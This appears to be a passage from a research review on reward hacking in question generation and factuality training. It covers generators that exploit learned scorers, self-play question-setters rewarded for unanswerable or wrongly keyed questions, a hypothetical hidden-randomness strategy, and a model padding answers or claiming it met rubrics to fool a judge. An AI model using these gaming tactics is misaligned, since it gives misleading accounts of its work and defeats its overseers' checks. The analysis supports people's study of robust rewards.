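The outputs suggest how each generator obtained its reward. One passage names John and Charles Wesley as founders of the United Methodist Church, with "(anglicans)" straight after their names. A generator trained only on the question-answering reward produced "who in anglicans ?", which is hardly a question but directs the answering model to the right place. The generator trained only on the language-model reward repeated the phrase "according to the writings of the church 's founders", which is a probable string of words.

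Across all the rated questions, including some written after this training, the question-answering score had a correlation of 0.439 with human ratings of relevance, and the language-model score had a correlation of 0.355 with human ratings of fluency. Both scores identified the worst questions fairly well, and good questions usually scored well, but a high score didn't clearly distinguish a good question from a mediocre one.

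Hosking and Riedel also tried a reward that could adapt. They trained a classifier to distinguish human questions from generated ones, and rewarded the generator for passing as human. In some runs, they kept training the classifier alongside the generator. The generator got better at fooling the classifier, by about 10 percentage points, but people rated the questions from one version of it as worse than the original generator's.

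Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, tested answerability more directly. They used HotpotQA's multi-fact questions. Their answering model, SpanBERT, gives each word in the document a probability of being the start of the answer, P_start, and a probability of being its end, P_end. The reward is

R = −log(1 − m + ε), where m = max √(P_start(i) × P_end(j)).

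The maximum runs over all stretches of text from word i to word j, up to a set length, and ε is a tiny number that prevents a logarithm of zero. If the model gives its most probable answer a start and end probability of 0.9 each, m is 0.9 and the reward is about 2.30. If both probabilities are 0.5, the reward is 0.69.

The formula doesn't use an answer key, so it rewards the answering model's confidence whether or not the answer is right. It also has no term for "no answer". If SpanBERT confidently picked 1934 as the answer to Q4, the question would receive a high reward despite its false premise. Q2 is sound but takes several steps to answer, so it could easily get a lower reward.

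Training on this reward raised it. Human raters then judged questions on 200 documents without knowing which system wrote each question. They rated answerability only for readable questions, so the last column of the table combines the readability and answerability figures.

| Reward used in training | Unreadable | Answerable, if readable | Both readable and answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 0.67 | 59% |
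| Fluency | 10.7% | 0.61 | 54% |
| Relevance | 4.4% | 0.70 | 67% |
| Answerability | 11.0% | 0.46 | 41% |
| All three | 10.0% | 0.53 | 48% |

With the answerability reward, the share of answerable questions fell from 0.67 to 0.46. This fall is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With the relevance reward, the share rose to 0.70, a change small enough to be due to chance. The relevance reward looks better when unreadable questions count as failures, because it reduced the number of these questions by more than half.

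BLEU-4, which measures word overlap with human questions, rose from 13.5 with every reward, including the one for answerability. It therefore didn't reveal the damage. Xie and colleagues attribute much of the gain to shorter questions. The original generator's questions were 44% longer than the human ones, and training shortened them.

The answerability reward failed partly because SpanBERT had learned a shortcut. Many HotpotQA questions ask for a date, so SpanBERT tended to be confident when a question contained "what year". Such questions made up 11.2% of the original generator's output and 45.0% after training on the answerability reward. One question with a high reward was "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?" SpanBERT gave low rewards to questions that needed reasoning, including a sound one about which organisation published a magazine that John Stoltenberg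 had edited. A generator that follows this reward learns to ask for dates and avoid reasoning. (A reward for difficulty pushes the other way and has problems of its own.)

The relevance reward came from a classifier that Xie and colleagues trained on human questions and three kinds of faulty ones: questions from another document, questions containing a name from outside the document, and questions that confuse two names from the document. These resemble mistakes that generators make. SpanBERT was trained to find answers to HotpotQA questions, which required little ability to recognise unanswerable ones. This difference in training probably explains much of the difference in results, along with SpanBERT's weak reasoning.

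A more carefully designed reward doesn't necessarily help either. Scialom and Staiano (*Ask to Learn*, 2019) knew of Hosking and Riedel's results and tried to prevent exploitation with a balanced reward. They wanted questions that follow naturally from a sentence but have their answer elsewhere in the paragraph, so the reward was the answering model's confidence given the rest of the paragraph, minus its confidence given the sentence alone. On data from SQuAD, training raised this difference from about −6 to 0 points. In human ratings of 50 samples, relevance rose from 2.54 to 2.65 and soundness fell from 3.21 to 3.09, but with so few samples, neither change is good evidence of an effect. On a second dataset, both confidences rose but the difference between them fell, so training didn't improve the reward itself.

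### Do better judges remove the problem?

These older systems used small networks as generators, and even SpanBERT was a weak reader by current standards. A current LLM judge would probably reject "who in anglicans ?" or a question about a book being "born" in some year. Xie and colleagues expected the answerability reward to become more effective as answering models improved.

The worked case partly supports this reply. Suppose a better scorer catches nine tenths of the questions that fooled the old one, so that only 0.5% of candidates still fool it. The chance of keeping a valid question becomes 0.995ⁿ − 0.395ⁿ, which peaks at 97% with six candidates and is 90% with 20, but falls to 37% with 200. A scorer that is ten times harder to fool therefore allows about ten times as many candidates before the same decline. Whether that is enough depends on how hard the developer optimises. Reinforcement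 learning can optimise much harder than a choice among 20 candidates, because each update makes the highest-scoring kinds of question more common.

*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, February 2026) gives the reply its best support. The team trained a model to write questions that a peer reviewer might ask about a research paper. Experts rated 572 question-paper pairs without knowing whether a person or a model had written the question. They scored each question 0 or 1 for effort (does answering it take real thought?), evidence (does it cite specific content?) and grounding (is it about this paper rather than papers in general?). The team trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then used it to train Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning.

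The reward model agreed with 72% of the expert ratings in a test set. A program that always predicted 0 would have been about as accurate, because roughly three quarters of the ratings appear to have been 0, judging by the average scores of the four sources. However, the reward model was over 70% accurate on both the 0s and the 1s, while such a program would get every 1 wrong.

The next table compares expert ratings of the finished system with the reward model's scores. Both totals run from 0 to 3.

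| Who wrote the questions | Experts | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1.57 | Not given |
| o3 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| IntelliAsk-32B | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B, before training | Not given | 0.28 |

There is no sign that IntelliAsk learned to exploit the reward model. If it had, the reward model should overrate it compared with models that never trained on that reward. But the experts scored IntelliAsk 0.11 points higher than the reward model did, and the gaps for o3 and Gemini were similar, at 0.08 and 0.09. The comparison is approximate because the experts saw only a sample of the test papers.

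In separate pairwise comparisons, IntelliAsk won 81% to 96% of the votes against three models, including the untrained Qwen3 32B. Training on a learned score therefore seems to have improved the questions in the raters' judgement, as the relevance reward did in 2020. But Sharma and colleagues did the rating themselves, though blind, and IntelliAsk's total was still less than half that of human reviewers. None of the three criteria covers whether a question is answerable or has a false premise, so the result doesn't show that validity improved.

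Sharma and colleagues also used the reward model for best-of-n selection. With 16 candidates instead of one, the average reward rose from 0.69 to 1.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 1.27 to 2.13 for GPT-5. Annotators inspected the samples, but the paper gives no average human rating for the selected questions. These gains alone don't show that the selected questions were better, because in the worked case the average score rises just as smoothly while validity collapses.

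*SAGE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains on a score closer to validity. The system generates new versions of existing multiple-choice questions, and a verifier is trained on human labels to accept a version only if it fits the requested type of change, has the right key and has exactly one correct answer. A version must meet all three conditions, whereas Wang and Katsaggelos use a weighted score with four parts. Reinforcement learning with the verifier as the reward raised the pass rate from 90.5% to 91.8%, as measured by the same verifier.

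The verifier's accuracy of 90.2%, recall of 94.5% and F1 of 94.3% imply that about 86% of the test versions were valid and that the verifier accepted over a third of the invalid ones. If those error rates stayed constant during training, the rise of 1.3 points in the pass rate would mean about two points more valid questions. But the pass rate could also have risen because the generator learned to write more of the invalid questions that the verifier accepts. However, Li and colleagues report that the finished benchmark is comparable in quality to one that people had annotated.

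### Which remedies work?

Xie and colleagues recommend checking how well a reward correlates with human ratings before training on it. This would probably have ruled out their answerability reward, which had a low median for both answerable and unanswerable questions. But passing the check doesn't establish that a reward is safe. Hosking and Riedel's question-answering score correlated moderately with relevance, even with questions from the trained generators included, yet relevance fell after training that used it. *Whether or Where?* (2026) reports simulations of best-of-n selection in which selection could eventually reduce quality even when the scorer's rank accuracy (roughly, how often it orders candidates correctly) was as high as 0.828. With heavy-tailed errors, a higher correlation made the decline milder but didn't remove it.

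A more useful check is to have people read the highest-scoring questions. In the worked case, a random sample of 100 candidates would contain about five defective questions with high scores, and the correlation would still look excellent. The 100 highest-scoring of 2,000 candidates would nearly all be defective. This check still covers only the kinds of question that the generator already writes, and training can lead it to write new kinds.

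Hosking and Riedel suggest using the scores to filter or rerank questions instead of training on them, because the scores were most reliable for bad questions. In the worked case, filtering can be safer than reranking. A filter could discard every question that scores below 0.5 and pick one of the rest at random. Of the questions that pass, 60 in 65 (92%) are valid, however many candidates the generator writes, whereas best-of-n selection never does better than 81%. But a stricter cut-off of 0.9 would keep only defective questions.

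In HalluciBot's rewriting test, selection improved HalluciBot's own verdicts far more than accuracy, which shows the risk in reranking. Filtering works best if the generator has never been trained on the same score. Li and colleagues use their verifier for both training and filtering, so the final filter can't remove the invalid questions that the generator has learned to get past it. They train the generator because filtering alone is wasteful. In the earlier benchmark they built on, only 46% of generated candidates survived quality control.

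Other methods restrict how far optimisation can go. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises candidates that look unusual compared with the scorer's training data. In one example, a long, wrong answer in the wrong format had a higher reward than 99.8% of responses, and the penalty correctly marked it as unusual. This penalty should catch "who in anglicans ?", but a fluent question with a false premise may not look unusual. Developers also commonly penalise a model during training for moving far from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that this doesn't solve the problem when the reward has heavy-tailed errors.

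Using one judge for training and another for grading avoids the circularity in the *SAGE* pass rates. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) does this for educational responses by using Gemini 3 Flash, which plays no part in the reward, for its final comparison. A separate grader also has to be capable enough to grade reliably. *KT4EQG* (2026) trains an 8B generator of practice exercises but measures their answerability with a smaller model, Qwen3 4B.

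Judges can also share errors. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or abstain, using LLM judges to supply the reward. On training questions, the judge used to train a model accepted that model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, so a second judge would have caught many of these errors. But the judges also tended to reject the same right answers, such as the capitals of former states. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three other judges also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases, and a majority vote of five judges didn't solve this.

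Those figures are for answers, but the worked case shows what similar overlap would mean for questions. With 20 candidates, 64% of the kept questions are defective. Suppose a second judge's only errors are to pass some of these defective questions, which the first scorer also passed. If it passes 12.5% of them, the first scorer's rate on unselected defective questions, the measured defect rate will be 56%. If it passes 80% of them, the measured rate will be only 13%. A bad result from a second judge is therefore more informative than a good one, unless people have checked that the two judges make different mistakes.

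New human ratings of the optimised questions are the most reliable remedy, and they revealed the failures in 2019 and 2020. They are useful only if they cover questions from the final system. In the worked case, a developer who collected ratings with four candidates and then switched to 20 would believe that 80% of the questions were valid when only 36% were. The raters should also judge questions from the original generator, without knowing which generator produced each question. Without that comparison, the ratings can't show what the optimisation changed. Raters also have to judge validity directly. Hosking and Riedel's workers rated only fluency and relevance, so their ratings would not reliably identify fluent, relevant questions with false premises.

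Smaller declines take more ratings to detect. Xie and colleagues detected a fall of 21 points with about 200 questions per system. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% valid to 80%, a developer would need about 900 questions per system. An automatic filter can still do most of the daily screening, with people rating a random sample of the questions that pass. Developers should repeat this check whenever the generator, the scorer or the number of candidates changes.

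## What happens when questions are rewarded for making models fail?

Some developers train a question generator to write questions that another model gets wrong or answers inconsistently. They want training material of the right difficulty, because a model learns little from questions it always answers correctly or can never answer. In self-play training, a question generator writes questions and a solver answers them, and often both are the same model with different instructions. The generator is rewarded when the solver struggles, and the solver is rewarded when its answer matches the answer key. As the solver improves, the generator has to write harder questions, and people don't need to write or label any of them.

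Faulty questions also make a solver struggle. Goodhart's law therefore applies in a particularly direct way, since some defects raise the reward by themselves.

### Which questions earn the most?

R-Zero, a self-play system from 2025, starts with no human-written questions or keys. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the key. Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, give the question-setter's reward as min(p, 1 − p), where p is the share of answers that match the most common one. Doubling it so that the maximum is 1 gives

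reward = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|.

An unanswerable question can receive a higher reward than a sound one. Nobody recorded the answer to "Ada Lunn tossed a coin on the night the lighthouse opened. Was it heads or tails?" If the solver answers "heads" half the time, p is 0.5 and the question receives the maximum reward of 1. A sound question that the solver gets right seven times in ten has a p of 0.7 and receives only 0.6. With ten answers per question, sampling noise narrows the gap, and the average rewards are about 0.75 and 0.58.

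This reward is highest when the answers split evenly between two options, not when they are most scattered. If ten answers to "Who designed the tower?" give ten different names, p is 0.1 and the reward is 0.2. For Q3, which doesn't specify which Lunn it is about, the reward is 1 if the answers split evenly between 19 and 44 years.

Other systems do have an answer key. In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the question-setter receives an answer, searches Wikipedia for related facts and writes a question that should lead to that answer. The solver then makes five attempts with the same search tool, and the question-setter's reward is 1 minus the solve rate. If the key is wrong and the solver always finds the true answer, the solve rate is 0 and the question-setter gets the full reward unless a filter removes the question.

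Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, have the question-setter read a document and take both the question and the key from it. The solver doesn't see the document. If s is the solve rate, the reward is

exp[−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02],

which peaks at 1 when the solver matches the key half the time. The table applies the three formulas to invented cases with ten answers each.

| Question | Solver's answers | R-Zero | Search Self-play, before filtering | SPICE |
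|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but fairly hard | 7 right, 3 giving the same wrong answer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.92 |
| The coin toss, with the key "heads" | 5 heads, 5 tails | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Q5, with the wrong key "Ada Lunn" | 10 "Tom Lunn" | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| "Who designed the tower?", with an invented key | 10 different names, none matching | 0.2 | 1 | 0.04 |

All three formulas rank the coin toss above the sound question. They differ on wrong keys, which are the best possible outcome for the question-setter in Search Self-play but nearly worthless in SPICE. (R-Zero's formula ignores any key that the question-setter supplies.)

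SPICE is more likely to reward a question that can't be answered without the document when the question is multiple choice. If the solver guesses among four options and two of its eight guesses match the key, the question gets a reward of 0.82. A sound question that the solver answers correctly seven times in eight gets only 0.37.

### What happened to the questions during training

According to Selvendran and Zhang, the R-Zero paper reports that the accuracy of its majority-vote answer labels fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds of training, and that the solver's performance declined after the third. By then, more than a third of the labels were wrong, so training was rewarding the solver for many false answers. This drop can't be used to tell how many questions were invalid, because a majority vote can also be wrong on a valid question that is hard.

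Lu and colleagues anticipated the problem with wrong keys and describe their game as "easily hacked" without a further check. They collect every document the question-setter found while writing a question and give them to a solver that can't search. They keep the question only if this solver's answer matches the key. For Q5, a competent reader of the lighthouse passage would answer "Tom Lunn", so the check would discard the question.

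They measured how this check affected the scores of the trained solver, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives its average accuracy on three sets of general questions and four sets that require combining several facts. In some runs, they also mixed unrelated documents into the check. The averages for the untrained model come from its scores on the individual sets.

| Training | General questions | Multi-fact questions |
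|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Self-play without the check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| With the check, no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With the check, one unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| With the check, four unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With the check, seven unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Self-play with the check raised accuracy on general questions by about ten points or more, but without it the model hardly improved. This is good evidence that unfiltered questions waste training. However, the checking model had 32 billion parameters and the model in training had 7 billion, so some of the benefit may come from the larger model's judgement. The results for multi-fact questions rise and fall irregularly with the number of unrelated documents, so the advantage of using exactly four may be partly due to chance.

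The unrelated documents are there to block questions that make sense only in the context of what the question-setter has read. If it has read five biographies, it can ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which has a clear answer only among those five people. More documents make such questions harder to pass off as sound.

The checks don't block every ambiguous question, because they test whether the evidence leads to the key, not whether other answers would be just as good. In one example from Lu and colleagues, the question was just "Temptations singer", and the key was Otis Williams. Many people have sung in that group, but the question-setter's documents were mainly about Williams, so someone reading them could easily arrive at the key. Documents picked at random would rarely mention another member. A solver using the search tool answered "David Ruffin" in one attempt and "Otis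 Williams" in another.

Over one training run, the share of questions that passed all the filters rose from almost none to about half, probably partly because the model learned the required format. Lu and colleagues also tried penalising each rejected question by 0.1 instead of giving it no reward, and the share of valid questions collapsed towards zero. They explain that the penalty pushed the model away from its current behaviour, which made its output more random and even less likely to pass. SPICE uses the same penalty successfully, probably partly because it compares each question's reward with the average for a group of questions, so the model is still encouraged to produce the less bad ones.

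### A winning strategy for the question-setter

People add filters after they notice defects. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that a very capable question-setter could win without teaching the solver anything.

In their system, one model plants bugs in real software and then tries to repair them. Each bug comes with tests that a correct repair must pass. If the share of successful repairs is s, the reward for planting the bug is 1 − 1.8s when some attempts succeed and others fail. It is −0.8 when all attempts succeed or all fail, and −1 when the bug fails a set of consistency checks. With eight attempts that each have a probability p of succeeding, the expected reward for a bug that passes the checks is

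1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

This is highest when p is about 0.26, close to the roughly 0.2 that Wei and colleagues read from their graph. The question-setter therefore does best when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time, however much the solver improves.

A question-setter that writes its own tests could achieve this by including a test that passes at random with the ideal probability, like the earlier coin toss but with a weighted coin. The solver can't improve its chances, so it learns nothing, and the question-setter gets its best expected reward. In game theory, this strategy is called dominant because it does best whatever the opponent does. Wei and colleagues argue that requiring repeatable test results would not solve the problem, because a test could depend on arbitrary details of the submitted code. Even with fixed tests, the question-setter could hide random behaviour in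 software too tangled for the solver to understand. They note that this last version isn't strictly dominant, since the solver could make things worse, but it has no reason to.

The argument is theoretical, and Wei and colleagues think a question-setter might never find such a strategy if it has no information about the game it is playing. In practice, when they simply asked for bugs, the model mostly made trivial one-line changes, and the solver improved less than when the model was given more careful instructions.

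They also describe a question-setter with "tunnel vision", which asks only one kind of question and adjusts its difficulty. It could, for example, set longer and longer multiplications. Every question would have exactly one right answer and a correct key, so a validity filter would pass them all, but the solver would practise little besides multiplication. Filtering for validity doesn't guarantee useful questions.

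They recommend basing questions on large and varied collections of real material, and stopping the question-setter from moving far from its original instructions. When they rewarded the question-setter only for passing the consistency checks, and not for the solve rate, the solver did almost as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that a solve rate from a few attempts is too noisy to improve the question-setter much. If rewarding failure adds so little, a simpler option would be to drop that reward, which would also remove the incentive to write coin tosses.

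That result may not carry over to questions in prose, because software permits strong checks. A program can confirm that the tests pass on the original code and fail once the bug is present, and that every altered file contributes to the failure. In Search Self-play, training the question-setter and solver together gave an average accuracy of 49.5%, compared with 44.2% for training the solver alone. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of rewarding failure from the other effects of training the question-setter.

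### Do documents, filters or extra solvers help?

Liu and colleagues argue that self-play without outside material amplifies hallucination, because a model that trains on its own false questions and answers produces more of them. Taking answer keys from documents gives each answer a source, but a key can still be wrong if the question-setter misreads the document. The validity check in SPICE would not catch this, because a question counts as "valid" if it has the right format and a program can parse it.

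*WIST* (2026) replaces SPICE's fixed collection of documents with web pages. The system divides a subject into a tree of narrower topics, checks most new topics against Wikipedia titles and retrieves pages for the narrowest ones. Li, Li and colleagues compared it with R-Zero and SPICE on eleven benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST |
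|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 33.3 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.1 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| OctoThinker 3B | 13.2 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| OctoThinker 8B | 22.9 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 32.6 |

SPICE beat R-Zero by 0.5 to 2.7 points, so documents seem to help. But R-Zero gained 3.4 to 9.3 points over the untrained models without any documents. A solver can evidently improve even when many of its training labels are wrong, so its improvement is weak evidence that the questions were valid. WIST did worse than SPICE on the smallest model, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise in web pages. They also say their approach works best where a program can reliably check answers, as in mathematics, and that fields with several acceptable answers, such as law and medicine, are harder.

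*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that can exclude coin-toss questions. A question enters the solver's training only if its most common answer has a clear lead over the second most common. If the required ratio were 2, a question with seven votes to three would pass and one with six to four would fail. An even split between heads and tails would fail at any ratio above 1. The filter also removes sound questions when the solver's answers are split too evenly between the right answer and one wrong answer, and it keeps ambiguous questions that the solver usually interprets the same way.

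However, the filter applies only to the solver's training. The question-setter still receives R-Zero's reward, which is highest for evenly split questions that the filter then discards. The full system also records the solver's recurring mistakes and writes questions about them. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 57.4% on average, compared with 53.8% for R-Zero, but that difference reflects the whole design and not just the filter.

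Selvendran and Zhang add more solvers. They worry that a question can look easy because it suits one model's habits, so they reward questions on which different solvers disagree. Their panel consists of one Qwen model at two sampling temperatures and a smaller Llama model. Each solver answers ten times and puts forward its most common answer. The disagreement score is the entropy of the three answers divided by ln 3, so it is 0 if all three agree, about 0.58 if two agree and 1 if all differ. The question-setter's reward is

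min(p, 1 − p) + 0.5 × disagreement − a penalty for repetition,

where p now covers all 30 answers.

This reward doesn't lower the relative value of the coin-toss question. If the 30 answers split evenly, and two solvers mostly answer heads while the third mostly answers tails, the reward is 0.5 + 0.29 = 0.79. If instead both Qwen solvers always answer a sound question correctly and the Llama model always makes the same mistake, p is 0.67 and the reward is 0.33 + 0.29 = 0.62. Disagreement between models can reveal a weakness that wouldn't show up with one model, but models also disagree when they have to guess.

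The reported gain is also small. Average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics rose from 44.35% to 45.69%, while accuracy on easier school problems fell by 0.6 points. The gain of 1.2 points on MATH-500, one of the competition sets, amounts to six questions. Selvendran and Zhang ran one more round of question-writing than the R-Zero baseline had, so the extra round could account for some of the improvement. During that round, the disagreement score rose from 0.61 to 0.72, so the question-setter did learn to produce disagreement, but this could come from harder questions or from more ambiguous ones.

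### Rewording a question until the model fails

Other researchers start from questions with known answers and search for rewordings that make a model hallucinate. SECA is one such search. It requires each rewording to keep the original meaning, because otherwise the original answer key may no longer apply. Without this requirement, a search could drop "Ada" from "How long did Ada Lunn keep the light?" and produce Q3. An answer of 44 years would then count as a hallucination, although it is true of Tom.

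If a reworded question keeps its meaning, the answer key still applies, and a wrong answer shows that the model is sensitive to wording. But a person or program has to check the meaning, and a search for failures tends to select rewordings that the checker wrongly accepted. Suppose 1,000 rewordings pass the check, but 50 of them have changed the meaning. If the model's answer differs from the key on 90% of those 50 and on 5% of the other 950, the search finds about 45 false failures and 48 real ones. Nearly half of the reported failures then come from faulty questions, although 95% of the accepted rewordings kept their meaning.

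Errors in judging the answers add to this. The human annotator accepted about one in ten of the answers that SECA's evaluator flagged, and that share would be larger if real hallucinations were rarer than in the annotated sample. People would therefore learn more about the reported failures by rereading them, with the original question, the new wording and the answer side by side, than by checking a random sample of rewordings.

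### What a high failure rate shows

A high failure rate shows only that the solver's answers often differ from the answer keys, not why they differ. In SPICE, Liu and colleagues tested questions from successive stages of the question-setter's training on one fixed solver, and its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. They interpret the drop as a sign that the question-setter learned to write harder problems, which is plausible because SPICE gives almost no reward for questions the solver never gets right.

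But the pass rate could fall by the same amount without any valid question becoming harder. Suppose all the questions were valid at the start, and the solver still passes 55% of valid questions but never matches the key on invalid ones. If v is the share of questions that are valid, the pass rate is 0.55v, which equals 35% when v is about 0.64. An increase in invalid questions from none to about 36% would therefore produce the whole decline. A mixture of harder questions and more invalid ones would also fit the figures.

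Human labels would separate these explanations. Suppose a solver fails 650 of 1,000 questions, and people who haven't seen its answers find that 260 of the failed questions and 20 of the passed ones are invalid. The solver failed 390 of the 720 valid questions, or 54%. The reported failure rate of 65% would overstate the failure rate on valid questions by 11 points, and 28% of the question set would need repair or removal.

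## How can an answering model lower its score without becoming more truthful?

Some developers also train answering models by rewarding them for a low share of unsupported claims. Several changes to an answer lower that share without making the model more truthful. The table starts from an answer about the Harrow Point lighthouse that makes 20 claims, two of them unsupported.

| Change to the answer | Supported claims | All claims | Unsupported share |
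|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Keep only the two safest claims | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Restate the opening date ten more times | 28 | 30 | 0.07 |
| Keep two claims and add 38 true ones about lighthouses in general | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Reword one unsupported claim so that the judge accepts it | 19, by the judge's count | 20 | 0.05 |

Deleting only the two unsupported claims, which is what a reader would want, would also bring the share to 0, so it gets the same score as deleting 18 claims.

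Abstention has the same effect across a set of questions. Suppose a model answers five easy questions with no unsupported claims and five harder ones with 40% of its claims unsupported. Its average unsupported share is 0.2. If it abstains on the harder five, the average over the questions it answers falls to 0, although the model itself has not improved. The HALoGEN utility score, which counts abstentions on answerable questions as failures, falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

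### Rewarding precision

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on precision, which is one minus the share of unsupported claims. They measured precision with VeriScore, which extracts claims from an answer and checks them by web search. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but little of it was about Wildes.

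Their remedy was a reward with three parts. For an answer with F supported claims out of T, it is

F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B,

where B is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards detail and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much each counts.

The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also penalizes very short answers. Two supported claims out of two score 0.67, while 18 out of 20 score 0.86. An answer with only supported claims would need at least seven of them to beat the longer answer on this term.

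Chen and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning with several versions of this reward, and compared the results with two simpler kinds of training. In the first of these, the model imitated the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question. In the second, it also learned from pairs of answers that differed in precision but had nearly the same length. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, as a judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

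| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | Not given | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | Not given | 37.8% |
| Precision reward | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
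| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward that produced the highest precision also produced the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that true but less relevant general statements in these answers had inflated both precision and detail. Adding a relevance term to the reward largely fixed this, and they chose the version with precision and relevance as their main model.

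Saying less was a smaller problem than one might expect. Imitation cut supported claims by a quarter, but reinforcement learning on precision alone raised them from 23.5 to 30.0 and lowered total claims only from about 46 to 40. Unsupported claims roughly halved, so at least part of the improvement was probably real.

The relevance term is weaker than the results suggest. The main model used μ = 0.1, so the bonus can offset a precision gap of at most 0.1. An off-topic answer with 50 true claims gets a reward of 0.98, while a relevant answer with 18 true claims out of 20 gets 0.96 even with the bonus. Such extreme answers may have been rare in training, because each update compared only four samples per question.

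Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results, citing the cost. They evaluated the model with the original version of VeriScore, using different underlying models from those used in training. This guards against a model that has learned the quirks of one checker, but not against weaknesses of the method. They also replaced the much smaller judge used in training with GPT-4o.

The win rate doesn't reliably measure truthfulness either, because a model can have the higher win rate and still hallucinate more. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model that Chen and colleagues tested without further training, had a win rate of 68.0% against Qwen 2.5 32B, but its precision was 38.3%, compared with Qwen 2.5's 51.4%.

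Other experiments reward factual statements within a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) splits the reasoning into sentences and has an LLM judge whether the evidence entails each one. The reward combines these judgments with the correctness of the final answer. This should discourage reasoning full of true but irrelevant statements, because such reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. However, the method works only for questions whose answers a program can check.

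Another weakness is that a single factuality reward for a whole response doesn't show the model which part was wrong. *FARCA* (2026) assigns credit to particular parts instead, and takes into account how reliable each verification is. The paper reports better factuality without a loss of reasoning performance. More precise credit doesn't by itself stop a model from adding trivial facts, since those would pass verification too.

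### Repetition and padding

A model can improve its score by repeating a correct claim if the claim extractor doesn't merge duplicates. Ten restatements of the opening date, for example, would count as ten claims and raise both the precision and the detail terms. The detail term above reduces the benefit of each further claim but never removes it.

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) shows how far a model can take this, in an experiment that trained Qwen 2.5 7B to answer chemistry questions with software tools. One reward measured only recall, the share of the necessary calls that the model made, and didn't penalise extra calls. With this reward, the model learned to make 18.33 calls per question, although the reference solutions needed only 3.15 on average. About half of its calls were repeats, and in 97% of attempts it used up its allowance without giving an answer. Recall was 98%, but precision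 was 20%. With rewards that also included precision, the model made about three calls per question, at most 4% of them repeats, and always finished.

Tool calls are easier to score than claims because a program can compare them with a known list. For written answers, *Eat Your Precision* (2026) uses a rubric, a list of items a good answer should contain. Rubric recall is the weighted share of those items that the answer covers. Precision is the share of the answer's units that are both correct and necessary, so a true but unnecessary statement lowers precision. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of rubric recall and precision.

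Suppose a rubric has ten equally important items, and recall and precision have equal weight. An answer that covers each item once, with no other content, gets a reward of 1. If it repeats all ten items and the grader treats the repeats as unnecessary, precision falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0.67. An answer that correctly covers only two items, with no other content, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.2, so it gets 0.33. The reward thus penalises both brevity and padding. However, somebody has to know in advance what a good answer should contain, and the grader has to recognise a restatement even when the wording changes.

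### Writing for the judge

A model can also lower its score by rewording its claims so that the judge accepts more of the unsupported ones. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, ten of them unsupported, and the judge wrongly accepts two of those ten. The measured share of unsupported claims is 0.4. If adding "according to the keeper's log" leads the judge to accept eight of the ten, the measured share falls to 0.1, while the true share remains 0.5.

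*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a similar effect with rubrics for science questions. One model first learned to imitate answers that a teacher had written to satisfy the rubrics. During reinforcement learning, it increasingly wrote that its answer was correct or met the requirements, without supplying the required content. After 600 steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of its responses. When the same judge, Qwen3 32B, regraded the flagged responses and was told not to give credit for these assertions alone, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

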